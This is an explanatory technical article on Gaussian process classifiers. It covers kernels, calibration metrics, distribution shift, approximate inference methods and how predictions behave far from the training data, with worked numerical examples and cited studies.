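# Gaussian process classifiers: calibrated uncertainty under distribution shift, and where it fails

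## What is a Gaussian process classifier, and when is its uncertainty right?

A Gaussian process classifier is a statistical method that learns from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "car" or "pedestrian", and returns a probability for each class when given a new input. Many common classifiers do this by finding one function that fits the examples well and reading the probability off it. A Gaussian process classifier averages over all the functions that fit the examples, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. Where those functions give different probabilities for an input, the average tends to be closer to equal across the classes. This is the main reason researchers have recommended the method for systems that must detect when an input is unlike their training data.

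Prediction with Gaussian processes, which geostatisticians call kriging, goes back at least to work by Kolmogorov and Wiener in the 1940s, according to *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998). Williams and Barber applied it to classification and tried to account for every source of uncertainty in the model, which earlier treatments typically had not done.

### Why a machine needs more than the right answer most of the time

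Suppose that a self-driving car's vision system encounters an object it has never seen, a trailer lying on its side, and classifies the road as clear with 99% confidence. The car can go or stop. In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues describe the standard rule for such a choice, which is to take the action with the lower expected loss, the sum of each outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. Say that a collision has a loss of 50 and a needless stop has a loss of 1. At 99% clear, going has an expected loss of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 and stopping has one of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so the car goes and hits the trailer. If the system had made the same mistake with 60% confidence, the expected loss would have been 20 for going and 0.6 for stopping, so the car would have stopped and been briefly delayed.

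Engineers usually judge classifiers by precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that the system detects). Both measures count a mistake made with 60% confidence the same as one made with 99%. Grimmett and colleagues want an "introspective" classifier, which is uncertain when it is wrong and confident when it is right. That uncertainty helps only if the system can take a cautious action, and if taking it needlessly does less harm than failing to take it when needed. They point out that the reverse holds for automatic emergency braking in a car with a human driver, where a needless stop is the worse error. The system then does not brake when the classifier is uncertain.

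Unfamiliar inputs are also common. The same parked car looks different in rain and at dusk, and no training set covers everything a robot will encounter in years of operation.

### The latent function and its kernel

Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, wrote the standard textbook on the subject, and its chapter *Regression* contains the formal definition. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Two things fix such a distribution completely: a mean for each input, which modellers usually set to zero, and a covariance for each pair of inputs. In symbols,

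f(x) ∼ GP(0, k(x, x′)).

The covariance lets an observation at one input inform predictions at others. Suppose the function has prior mean 0 and variance 1 at each of two inputs, and the covariance between the two values is 0.9. Learning that the function equals 2 at one input moves the expected value at the other from 0 to 1.8 and cuts the variance there from 1 to 0.19. With a covariance of 0.01, the expected value moves only to 0.02 and the variance barely changes.

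A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, and a Gaussian quantity can take any value, so the classifier does not put the Gaussian process on the probability itself. It puts it on a latent function, an unobserved real-valued function f, and passes the value of f through an S-shaped squashing function. Williams and Barber use the logistic function:

probability of class 1 at x = s(f(x)), where s(f) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)).

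The logistic function maps a latent value of 0 to 50%, 2 to 88% and 5 to 99.3%. The usual alternative is the probit function, s(f) = Φ(f), where Φ(f) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below f. The two have a similar shape near zero, but the probit approaches 0 and 1 faster. The training data contain only class labels, not values of f, so the classifier infers a distribution over latent functions from the labels and averages s(f) over it.

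The kernel is the function k that supplies the covariances, and it contains most of the modelling assumptions. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) describe it in their textbook chapter *Covariance Functions* as the part of the model that defines nearness or similarity. An input therefore counts as unlike the training data only if it is dissimilar under the kernel.

Two kernels matter most for what follows. The linear kernel is

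k(x, x′) = a + b (x · x′),

where x · x′ is the inner product of the two inputs and a and b are positive constants. Its latent functions are straight lines, or flat planes when the inputs have several dimensions. Together with the logistic function it gives a Bayesian form of logistic regression, in which a flat surface separates the two classes. The prior variance at an input, k(x, x), grows with the size of the input.

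The squared-exponential kernel, also known as the RBF kernel, is

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²).

This kernel is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the difference between the two inputs. One of its two settings, the length-scale ℓ, is the distance over which the correlation decays. Two latent values have a prior correlation of 0.61 at one length-scale apart, 0.14 at two, and 0.01 at three, so a training example three length-scales away has almost no effect on the prediction. *The Kernel Cookbook*, an online guide to choosing kernels, puts the practical limit of extrapolation at about one length-scale beyond the data.

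The signal variance σ² is the prior variance of the latent function at any single input. Williams and Barber note that in a classifier it controls how extreme the probabilities can get. With σ = 0.5, about 95% of the prior latent values lie between −1 and 1, which the logistic function turns into probabilities between 27% and 73%. With σ = 5, the same range runs from −10 to 10, and the probabilities run from below 0.01% to above 99.99%.

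Practitioners usually choose these settings by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels under the model. The choice changes the reported uncertainty a good deal. In an example from the *Regression* chapter, which uses numerical targets instead of classes, Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a process with a length-scale of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, then fitted the data with the wrong length-scale. With a length-scale of 0.3, the error bars widened rapidly between and beyond the data points. With a length-scale of 3, the fitted function varied slowly and the estimated noise was 0.89, nearly nine times its true value. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the correct setting here, but the example shows that a Gaussian process's reported uncertainty depends on its kernel. The averaging does not correct for a kernel that describes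 the problem poorly.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies of the classes. For example, among the inputs to which it gives an 80% probability of class 1, about 80% belong to class 1. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) defines perfect calibration more strictly, as agreement with the long-run frequency at every input, and notes that nobody can verify this from a finite test set. In practice, people group predictions into bins and compare the average predicted probability in each bin with the observed class frequency.

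The most popular summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Confidence here means the probability of the predicted class. For each bin one takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy, weights it by the share of predictions in the bin, and adds up the results. Here is a made-up test of a two-class classifier on 100 inputs:

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
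|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The ECE is 0.08, but merging the two lower bins reduces it to 0.04 without any change in the classifier. The 50 predictions in the merged bin have a mean confidence of 0.72 and an accuracy of 0.70, because underconfidence in one half cancels overconfidence in the other. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues name this dependence on the binning as a major limitation of the ECE, along with its sensitivity to small test sets (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025).

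The ECE has two further weaknesses that matter for unfamiliar inputs. It is an average over the test set, so ordinary inputs dominate it. If five unfamiliar inputs among a thousand are all misclassified at 99% confidence, they can raise it by at most half a percentage point. A classifier can also have a low ECE without being useful. For example, one that assigns 50% probability to each of two classes for every input has an ECE of zero on a test set with equal numbers of both.

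### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift means that the training data and the data the classifier is used on come from different distributions. The term covers at least three situations, and "right" uncertainty does not mean the same thing in all of them.

Sometimes the classes stay the same but the conditions change. For example, a hospital buys a new mammography scanner, or a laboratory changes its tissue-staining protocol. Both are among the shifts that Roschewitz and colleagues study. Each image still has a correct label from the original classes, so anyone with labelled data from the new setting can compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies and compute the expected calibration error (ECE). The classifier's uncertainty is right if it is calibrated on the new data, which calibration on the old data does not guarantee. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420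 image classifiers, all neural networks rather than Gaussian processes, and found that improving calibration under shift often made it worse on unshifted data.

An input can also lie far from all the training data. For example, a classifier that predicts the sex of a fish from its length and weight might be given a fish three times as long as any in the training set. Some true proportion of fish that size are female, but we can estimate that proportion from the training data only by assuming how the latent function continues beyond them. A prediction near 50% may be cautious without being calibrated, because every fish that large could be female.

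A classifier cannot be calibrated on inputs from a class absent from its training data. Suppose a classifier trained on cars and pedestrians is tested on horses. Its two probabilities must sum to one, but a horse belongs to neither class, so no split between them is correct. Its accuracy on the horses is zero, while its confidence in the predicted class is at least 50%, or at least 1/c with c classes. The gap between confidence and accuracy is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly, so high uncertainty is the best possible result. A test on unseen classes therefore measures whether the classifier is uncertain, not whether its probabilities are accurate.

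Whether a class counts as absent depends on the list of labels. If the task is to detect pedestrians against a background class that covers everything else, the correct label for the horse is "background", and a confident answer can be right. An unseen class can also lie close to the training data. Some horses may fall among the cars in the features the system extracts from images, and a distance-based kernel then provides no sign that they are unfamiliar.

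### What the word "uncertainty" refers to

A predicted probability of 50% can have two causes. The classes may overlap, so that inputs with identical measurements can belong to different classes, and more data will not help. Or data may be missing, in which case collecting more would resolve the uncertainty. Researchers often call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

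Grefsrud and colleagues separate the two with a model simpler than a Gaussian process. Forget the inputs for a moment and estimate a single class probability from N observations, m of which belong to class 1. With a Beta(α, α) prior, a standard distribution for an unknown probability that here favours neither class, the estimate and its variance are

mean = (m + α) / (N + 2α), variance = mean × (1 − mean) / (N + 2α + 1).

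If α = 1, every value of the probability is equally plausible in advance. With no observations, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.29. After 1,000 observations, 500 of them in class 1, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 0.016. The predicted probability is the same in both cases, so only the standard deviation distinguishes ignorance from strong evidence that the two classes are equally likely.

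As α shrinks towards zero, the estimate approaches the observed frequency, which is unbiased. But in that limit, a single observation of class 1 gives a probability of 1 with a variance of 0, which is absurd after one trial. A larger α prevents this by pulling the estimate towards 0.5, which introduces bias. Grefsrud and colleagues conclude that calibration where data are plentiful must be discussed separately from predictions where data are scarce.

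In a Gaussian process classifier, three numbers go by the name of uncertainty. One is the entropy of the predictive probability, the class probability after averaging over the latent function. Grimmett and colleagues divide it by its maximum to get the normalised entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log_c pᵢ,

where c is the number of classes and the sum runs over all of them. It runs from 0 (certain) to 1 (undecided); with two classes, a probability of 90% gives 0.47 and one of 99% gives 0.08. Another is the latent variance, the posterior variance of f at the test input, that is, the variance that remains after training. The last is the class-probability spread, the posterior standard deviation of the class probability itself, which corresponds to the standard deviation in the Beta example.

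The three can disagree sharply. The table shows their values, computed with the logistic function, for three hypothetical test inputs whose latent values have Gaussian posteriors.

| Test input | Latent mean | Latent variance | Predictive probability | Normalised entropy | Class-probability spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many labels nearby, evenly mixed | 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.025 |
| No labels nearby | 0 | 9 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
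| Latent mean far from zero | 10 | 9 | 0.997 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Entropy does not distinguish the evenly mixed neighbourhood from the empty one, though only the empty one needs more data. The latent variance does distinguish them, but it is just as large in the bottom row, where the classifier is almost certain of the class. The latent mean there is more than three standard deviations from zero, so nearly every plausible latent function gives the same class, and the squashing function shrinks the remaining differences between them. A car that acted on the predictive probability alone could not detect the high latent variance.

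Published evaluations measure uncertainty in different ways. Grimmett and colleagues use normalised entropy, while Grefsrud and colleagues use the posterior standard deviation of the class probability. Evidence that a classifier is uncertain by one measure may not show whether it is uncertain by another.

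## How does it compute a class probability?

The steps from a prior over latent functions to a class probability are easiest to follow with a single training input, labelled class 1. In this example, the kernel is squared-exponential with σ = 5, the squashing function is the probit, and the new input lies one length-scale away from the training input.

### From the labels to the latent values

Let f = (f₁, …, fₙ) be the latent values at the n training inputs, and let each label yᵢ be +1 for class 1 and −1 for the other class. Before the labels come in, the latent values have the Gaussian prior

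p(f) = N(f | 0, K), with Kᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The labels depend on the function only through these n values, and each label depends only on its own. The likelihood of the labels is therefore a product:

p(y | f) = s(y₁f₁) × s(y₂f₂) × … × s(yₙfₙ).

One expression covers both classes because the logistic and the probit are both symmetric, so that s(−f) = 1 − s(f). Bayes' rule then gives the posterior,

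p(f | y) = p(y | f) p(f) / Z,

where Z, the marginal likelihood, is the constant that makes the posterior integrate to one.

In the example, the prior for the single latent value has mean 0 and variance 25. Multiplying this prior by Φ(f) removes most of its negative half, since a negative latent value would make the observed label unlikely. The posterior has mean 3.91 and variance 9.70.

### From there to a new input

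Let k* be the list of prior covariances between the new input x* and each training input. If we knew f exactly, the latent value at x* would be Gaussian with mean k*ᵀK⁻¹f and variance k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀK⁻¹k*, as in ordinary Gaussian process regression. We have only a posterior for f, so we average over it. When that posterior is a Gaussian with mean m and covariance A, the latent value at x* is also Gaussian, with

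mean μ = k*ᵀK⁻¹m,

variance v = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀK⁻¹k* + k*ᵀK⁻¹AK⁻¹k*.

*Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Kuss and Rasmussen, 2005) uses these formulas, arranged slightly differently, for every Gaussian approximation it studies. The variance is the prior variance at x*, minus the reduction we would get from knowing the training latent values exactly, plus the part of that reduction we lose because we can infer those values only roughly from the labels.

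At a distance of one length-scale, the prior correlation is 0.61, so the example gives μ = 0.61 × 3.91 = 2.37 and v = 25 − 9.20 + 3.57 = 19.37. The single label reduces the variance there by less than a quarter.

### Averaging through the squashing function

The predictive probability is the average of s over the latent value at x*:

p(class 1 at x*) = ∫ s(f*) N(f* | μ, v) df*.

For the probit this integral has a closed form, and the derivation is short. Φ(f*) is the probability that a standard normal variable z falls below f*. Averaging Φ(f*) over f* therefore gives the probability that z − f* is negative, where z and f* are independent. The difference z − f* is Gaussian with mean −μ and variance 1 + v, so

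p(class 1 at x*) = Φ(μ / √(1 + v)).

Chapter 3 of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook covers this result. The logistic function has no such formula, but Williams and Barber give an efficient approximation.

In the example, the predictive probability is Φ(2.37 / √20.37), or 70%. Applying Φ to the latent mean alone, without the averaging, would give Φ(2.37), or 99%. The next table holds the latent mean at 2 and changes only the variance.

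| Latent mean | Latent variance | Squashing the mean alone | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.977 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 99 | 0.977 | 0.579 |

However large the variance gets, the averaged probability stays above one half as long as the latent mean is positive. With two classes, then, averaging changes the confidence but never the more probable class. (With three or more classes it can change the class too, for instance when one class has a slightly higher latent mean than two rivals whose latent values are far more uncertain.)

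The averaging can still change what a system does. In the self-driving car example, suppose a collision has a loss of 50, a needless stop has a loss of 1, and the latent mean for "clear" is 3. With no latent variance, the probability of a clear road is 99.9% and the car goes. A latent variance of 3 lowers that probability to 93%, and the car stops.

### Four ways to replace the posterior

So far we have assumed that we know the mean and covariance of the posterior over f. A standard integral gives them when there is only one label, but with n labels the posterior is a Gaussian multiplied by n S-shaped curves, and its normalising constant is an n-dimensional integral with no closed form. In Kuss and Rasmussen's study, the integral for a data set of handwritten 3s and 5s has 767 dimensions.

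In Kuss and Rasmussen's geometric description of this posterior, each label reduces the probability of the half of the space where its latent value has the wrong sign, so n labels together favor one corner of the prior. The posterior has a single peak but is skewed. The peak stays close to the origin, while in many dimensions most of the probability lies well away from the origin. The approximations differ mainly in how they handle this skew.

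The Laplace approximation, which Williams and Barber described for this model, centres a Gaussian on the posterior's peak. Newton's method finds the peak, usually in a few steps. The curvature there sets the covariance, A = (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹, where W is a diagonal matrix holding the curvature of the log-likelihood for each label. In the one-label example, the peak is at 1.85 but the posterior mean is 3.91. The Gaussian puts 21% of its probability on negative latent values, compared with 6% for the true posterior. At the training input, Laplace gives class 1 a probability of 77%, whereas the exact probability is 91%.

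Expectation propagation, or EP, which Minka proposed in 2001, matches means and variances instead. It replaces each label's S-shaped curve with a Gaussian factor and improves the factors one at a time:

1. Remove one label's Gaussian factor from the current approximation.
2. Multiply what remains by that label's true S-shaped curve.
3. Compute the mean and variance of the product for that latent value, which have closed forms for the probit.
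4. Choose a new Gaussian factor that reproduces them, and go on to the next label.

EP cycles through the labels until the factors stop changing. A single pass gives assumed density filtering, which the informative vector machine uses. Kuss and Rasmussen could not prove that EP always converges for this model, but they never saw it fail to. With only one label, EP recovers the exact mean and variance, and its predictive probability in the example is 88%. The remaining error of three percentage points comes from treating a skewed posterior as Gaussian.

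Variational inference turns the problem into an optimisation. For any Gaussian q(f),

ln Z ≥ ln Z − KL(q ‖ posterior),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is zero only if they are identical. The right-hand side can be computed without knowing Z, so one adjusts q until it is as large as possible. The usual version for large data sets, the stochastic variational Gaussian process (SVGP), works with latent values at a few hundred inducing points instead of at every training input. The divergence in this direction punishes q heavily for covering latent values that the posterior rules out, but only lightly for missing some that it allows. The fitted Gaussian can therefore come out too narrow, which is one reason that Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*,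 give for avoiding it.

Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a long random walk through the possible values of f, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability, without assuming that the posterior is Gaussian. Each visited f yields a draw of the latent value at x*, and the predictive probability is the average of s over those draws. This average approaches the exact answer as the run gets longer, so researchers use the method as the standard for judging the others, but it is slow.

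### How large the errors are

Kuss and Rasmussen compared Laplace and EP with Monte Carlo on the handwritten digits, using the same kernel settings for all three. EP's probabilities were close to Monte Carlo's on both training and test images, but Laplace's were too close to 50%. For one training image, which they present as typical of the cases where the methods differ, the probability of class 1 was below 0.1% under EP and about 18% under Laplace. The Monte Carlo samples for that image matched EP.

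They then ran Laplace and EP on six standard data sets, fitting the kernel settings separately for each method. The table gives the error rate and the average information, in bits, that the predictions provide about a test label beyond what the class frequencies provide. Perfect predictions for two equally common classes would score 1 bit.

| Data set | Error, Laplace | Error, EP | Bits, Laplace | Bits, EP |
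|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crabs (sex) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.682 | 0.908 |
| Sonar | 15.36% | 13.85% | 0.439 | 0.537 |
| Ionosphere | 8.84% | 7.99% | 0.591 | 0.661 |
| Handwritten 3s and 5s | 2.27% | 2.21% | 0.849 | 0.902 |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 3.21% | 3.21% | 0.804 | 0.805 |
| Pima diabetes | 22.77% | 22.63% | 0.252 | 0.253 |

Laplace and EP have similar error rates because these depend only on the sign of the latent mean, which Laplace mostly gets right. Laplace's probabilities can be much worse than EP's. On the crabs data, both methods classify 98% of cases correctly, but their scores in bits correspond to a typical probability for the correct sex of about 94% with EP and 80% with Laplace. On the breast cancer and diabetes data, the two methods perform almost equally well.

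Laplace's approximation makes the classifier underconfident, even on familiar inputs such as the training examples. The classifier can report 80% where 94% is justified. This gap comes from the numerical approximation, so it doesn't indicate that the input is unusual.

The same experiments also tested a support vector machine. This classifier separates classes without modelling probabilities, so a correction fitted afterwards turned its scores into probabilities. On the crab data it also made 2% errors, but its predictions carried only 0.047 bits because in some cases it gave the wrong class a probability near 1. On the sonar, ionosphere and digit data, it did slightly better than EP on both measures. So on ordinary test data, a well-approximated Gaussian process classifier gives good probabilities, but not always the best ones.

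Three years later Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, extended the comparison to more methods. One example has only two training points, with opposite labels, so the exact posterior is available for comparison. The divergence from it was 0.118 for EP, 0.161 for the variational method described above, 0.557 for Laplace and 3.546 for an older variational method that bounds each label's curve separately. The Gaussian with the lowest possible divergence has the posterior's own mean and covariance, and it also scores 0.118. The measure therefore suits EP, which works by matching means and variances. From a much wider set of experiments, Nickisch and Rasmussen conclude that EP is almost always the method of choice unless computing time is very short.

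### Choosing the kernel's settings

The constant Z, the probability of the training labels under the model, also serves to choose the kernel's settings. It depends on the length-scale and signal variance through K:

Z = ∫ p(y | f) N(f | 0, K) df.

An example with two training points shows why a large Z indicates good settings. Suppose the signal variance is so large that the sign of each latent value determines its label. If the two latent values have prior correlation ρ, the probability that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). With a short length-scale, ρ is near 0 and Z is about 0.25, whatever the labels. With a longer one, say ρ = 0.9, Z rises to 0.43 if the labels agree and falls to 0.07 if they differ. Z is therefore larger with a long length-scale when neighbouring inputs share a label, and with a short one when their labels differ. For n training points, a model in which the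 labels are independent gives Z = 2⁻ⁿ, so settings that capture some pattern in the labels should give a larger Z.

An optimiser starts from some initial settings, runs one of the approximations to estimate ln Z and its gradient, adjusts the settings to increase ln Z, and repeats. Each round factorises the n × n matrix K, which takes time that grows with the cube of n. This method can use all the labelled data for training, whereas cross-validation has to hold some back and retrain for each candidate setting.

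Whether this picks good settings depends on the data and on the approximation. Kuss and Rasmussen computed ln Z and the test performance on a 21 × 21 grid of settings for the ionosphere and digit data. For Laplace, EP and Monte Carlo, settings with high marginal likelihood also gave good test predictions. EP's estimates of ln Z matched the Monte Carlo estimates to within Monte Carlo noise, while Laplace's differed systematically. They also evaluated the variational lower bound at EP's Gaussian, but the settings that maximised it predicted less well. The bound differs from ln Z by the divergence between q and the posterior, which varies with the settings, so maximising it partly favours settings for which the posterior is nearly Gaussian.

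The signal variance σ² is hard to learn from labels once it is large, because Z then depends almost entirely on the correlations between latent values, as in the two-point formula, where σ does not appear. For this reason, Kuss and Rasmussen's optimiser sometimes reached extremely large signal variances, and they suggest capping σ² at about 100,000. It may be impossible to tell σ = 50 from σ = 500 using the labels, although the prior latent variance differs by a factor of 100. This is a reason to be careful with latent variance as a measure of uncertainty. Fitted settings can also distort predictions far from the data.

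### Turning labels into regression targets

Gaussian process regression avoids these difficulties because, when the targets are numbers with Gaussian noise, the posterior is exactly Gaussian and takes one matrix calculation. Classification can use the same calculation by treating the labels 0 and 1 as numerical targets. This is fast and often accurate, but the outputs can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 and generally need to be corrected using held-out data before they can serve as probabilities.

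Milios, Camoriano and colleagues (2018), in *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification*, found better targets. They describe what one label tells us about the class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, the extension of the Beta distribution to several classes. Its parameter is 1 + α for the observed class and α for every other class, where α is a small positive number. One can draw from a Dirichlet by drawing an independent gamma variable for each class and dividing by their sum. Milios and colleagues replace each gamma variable with a log-normal one that has the same mean and variance. The logarithm of a log-normal variable is Gaussian, so each class now has a regression target with Gaussian noise. For a Dirichlet parameter a, the noise variance and the target are

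variance = ln(1 + 1/a), target = ln a − variance/2.

With α = 0.01, the observed class gets a target of −0.33 with variance 0.69, and every other class gets a target of −6.91 with variance 4.62. The method fits one latent function per class to these targets by ordinary regression. It then draws latent values from the exact posterior, exponentiates them, divides by their sum to get class probabilities, and averages over the draws. The only approximation to the likelihood is the log-normal step, which Milios and colleagues concede is imperfect for small values of a.

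Milios and colleagues choose the extra setting α by finding the value that gives the training labels the highest predictive probability. The best value ranged from 0.001 to 0.1 across their data sets. The marginal likelihood cannot be used to choose α, because raising α moves the targets of different classes closer together, which makes them easier to fit without improving the classifier.

The experiments compared the Dirichlet-based method with alternatives that included a variational Gaussian process classifier and plain regression on the labels. They used nine data sets with 2 to 26 classes and about 11,000 to 4 million training examples. In plots of accuracy against confidence, the Dirichlet-based method and the variational classifier were both well calibrated. Plain regression was well calibrated only after a correction fitted on a held-out fifth of the training data. The Dirichlet-based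 method's error rate tended to lie between those of the other two, and it trained orders of magnitude faster than the variational classifier. The test data came from random splits, so these results don't show how well calibrated the methods are under distribution shift.

On the two-class problems, the Dirichlet-based method gave a narrower spread of plausible class probabilities around its average than the other calibrated method did, although its predictive probabilities were about as well calibrated. A system that relies on the spread to detect missing data could therefore behave differently under the two methods, and calibration plots of the average prediction would not show this difference.

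### The return of full posterior sampling

For most of this history, Monte Carlo was used as a benchmark on small problems. Cooper, Booth and Gramacy (2025) report in *Modernizing full posterior inference for surrogate modeling of categorical-output simulation experiments* that the samplers of the late 1990s were practical only up to about 100 training points. In 2010, Murray and colleagues published elliptical slice sampling, which was much better, but each step still required a matrix factorisation whose computing time grew with the cube of n, and few people used it.

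Elliptical slice sampling draws a set of latent values f′ from the prior and proposes f cos γ + f′ sin γ, where f is the current set and γ is a random angle. It accepts the proposal if the likelihood of the labels under it exceeds a randomly chosen threshold. Otherwise it narrows the range of angles towards the current f and tries again, so every step ends in a new position. Drawing f′ is the slow part. Cooper and colleagues speed it up with the Vecchia approximation, which lets each latent value depend directly on at most 25 others. For n training points, the computation then grows in proportion to n × 25³, which is about 6,400 times less than n³ when n is 10,000.

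The classifier had to predict, from eleven properties of two stars, whether a simulation would end in a pair of black holes. With 10,000 training points, the paper's sampler and two variational methods, one of them SVGP, had similar accuracy. But the sampler beat both variational methods in all ten random splits on log score, the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. SVGP's log scores were so bad that they fell outside the plot's range. SVGP was better on another test, a jagged mathematical function of six inputs, where it had slightly higher accuracy and, at 10,000 training points, a better log score as well.

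Part of the sampler's advantage in these results may come from a signal variance suited to noise-free labels. Cooper and colleagues tried to sample the signal variance along with everything else, but it could become extremely large, as one would expect from the flat marginal likelihood. They set it by a rule instead. The rule finds the training point with the most neighbours of its own class that are closer than its nearest neighbour of the other class, and makes the signal variance large enough for the prior to allow near-certainty there. In a one-dimensional example with seven such neighbours, their preferred version of the rule gives a signal variance of about 20, while a more conventional version would give about 1. They justify the larger value by noting that a simulator always returns the same label for the same input, which is not true of, say, medical diagnoses.

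Zheng and colleagues have since sampled with about 300,000 training points by replacing K with a much smaller factorised approximation. They report better calibration than SVGP on images from a hospital absent from the training data. Cooper and colleagues sample the length-scale together with the latent values, but doing this at the larger scale would require a new factorisation at every step. Zheng and colleagues therefore fix the signal variance at 1 and choose a single length-scale beforehand, so their predictions average over latent functions but not over kernels.

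## How do linear and non-linear kernels differ far from the training data?

The kernel determines how far a label's influence extends. For a classifier with a single training example, we can calculate this influence exactly, without the approximations that larger problems require.

### One label, two kernels

Suppose the squashing function is the probit and the only training example, at x₁, belongs to class 1. We can then treat the label as the sign of a noisy latent value g = f + e, where e is standard normal noise drawn separately for each input. The label is class 1 when g is positive, which happens with probability Φ(f).

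Let g₁ and g* be the noisy latent values at the training input and at a new input x*. Before training they are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and their correlation is

ρ = k(x₁, x*) / √((k(x₁, x₁) + 1)(k(x*, x*) + 1)).

The two added ones are the noise variances. To find the probability that both values are positive, rescale each to variance 1 and write g₁ = a and g* = ρa + √(1 − ρ²) b, where a and b are independent standard normal variables. The point (a, b) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Both values are positive inside a wedge with angle π/2 + arcsin(ρ), out of a full circle of 2π, so the probability is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Dividing by 1/2, the prior probability that the training label is class 1, gives

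p(class 1 at x*) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

We can compare a squared-exponential kernel with signal variance 4 and length-scale 1 to a linear kernel without a constant, k(x, x′) = 4xx′. The linear kernel's latent functions are straight lines through the origin whose slope has prior variance 4. At the training example, x = 1, both kernels give the latent value a prior variance of 4, so ρ = 0.8 and the two classifiers agree there, but they differ elsewhere.

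| x | Squared-exponential | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (training example) | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| 2 | 0.661 | 0.834 |
| 3 | 0.535 | 0.844 |
| 4 | 0.503 | 0.848 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.852 |
| −10 | 0.500 | 0.148 |

With the squared-exponential kernel, the predicted probability returns to nearly 0.5 within three length-scales of the training data, whereas with the linear kernel, confidence rises with distance and levels off at 0.852. At x = −10, the linear classifier assigns 85% probability to the other class, although the training data contain no examples of it, because a line through the origin that is positive at x = 1 must be negative at x = −10.

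If we add a constant to the linear kernel, the line no longer has to pass through the origin. With k(x, x′) = 4 + 4xx′, the probability of class 1 peaks at 0.852 near x = 1.25, then levels off at 0.732 far to the right. Far to the left, it levels off at 0.268. These limits are closer to 50% than without the constant, but the probability still doesn't return to 50% far from the data.

### What the averaging contributes

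Grimmett, Paul and colleagues argue in *Knowing When We Don't Know* that plausible models differ more the farther a point is from the training data, so averaging over them makes the predictions there less extreme. They illustrate the argument with linear models. We can use the one-label example to check how much of this is true.

Recall that a Gaussian latent value with mean μ and variance v gives a predictive probability of Φ(μ / √(1 + v)). Far from the data, everything depends on how the latent mean grows compared with the latent standard deviation. In the linear example, the slope has a posterior mean of 1.43 and a posterior variance of 1.96. At x = 10, the latent mean is therefore 14.3 and the latent standard deviation is 14.0. At x = 1,000 both are a hundred times larger, and their ratio has barely moved. (The Gaussian formula puts the plateau at 0.846. The exact value differs slightly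 because the posterior is skewed.)

A classifier that used only the mean slope would report 99.8% at x = 2 and practically 100% at x = 10. Averaging lowers these predictions to about 85%, so Grimmett and colleagues are right that it moderates them. But the moderated prediction does not get closer to 50% as the distance grows, because most of the plausible lines stay on the same side of zero even as they spread apart.

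With the squared-exponential kernel, the latent mean shrinks toward zero with distance from the training example. It is 0.87 at one length-scale, 0.19 at two and 0.02 at three. Squashing the mean alone would give 0.81, 0.58 and 0.51, so the prediction would return to 50% even without averaging, though slightly farther from the example. This classifier's predictions are therefore near 50% far from the data mostly because of the kernel's shape. The averaging matters more at intermediate distances. At one length-scale, it lowers the prediction from 0.81 to 0.66.

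### Reversion to the prior

With any number of training examples, the latent mean at a new input is k*ᵀK⁻¹m, where k* lists the prior covariances between the new input and the training inputs. If the kernel decays to zero with distance, every entry of k* goes to zero as the input moves away from all the training data. The latent mean then goes to zero, and the latent variance returns to its prior value, σ². In a binary classifier with a zero prior mean, the predicted probability of each class returns to 50%, whatever the training labels and signal variance. With c classes and the same prior for each latent function, it returns to 1/c.

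*Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (Meronen, Trapp and Solin, 2021) attributes the conservative behaviour of stationary kernels outside the observed data to this reversion. Stationarity alone does not guarantee it, because a stationary kernel such as σ² cos(x − x′) repeats every 2π and never decays. The prior mean matters too. Adding a constant of 1 to the squared-exponential kernel in the one-label example changes the far prediction to 0.553, because the label then also provides evidence about an offset shared by all inputs. When there are many training examples and one class is more common, such an offset can keep distant predictions leaning towards that class.

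A support vector machine with the same squared-exponential kernel has a similar problem. Its score is a weighted sum of kernel values plus a fitted offset, so the score returns to the offset far from the data. The curve that turns scores into probabilities then assigns every distant input the same probability, which may be far from 50%.

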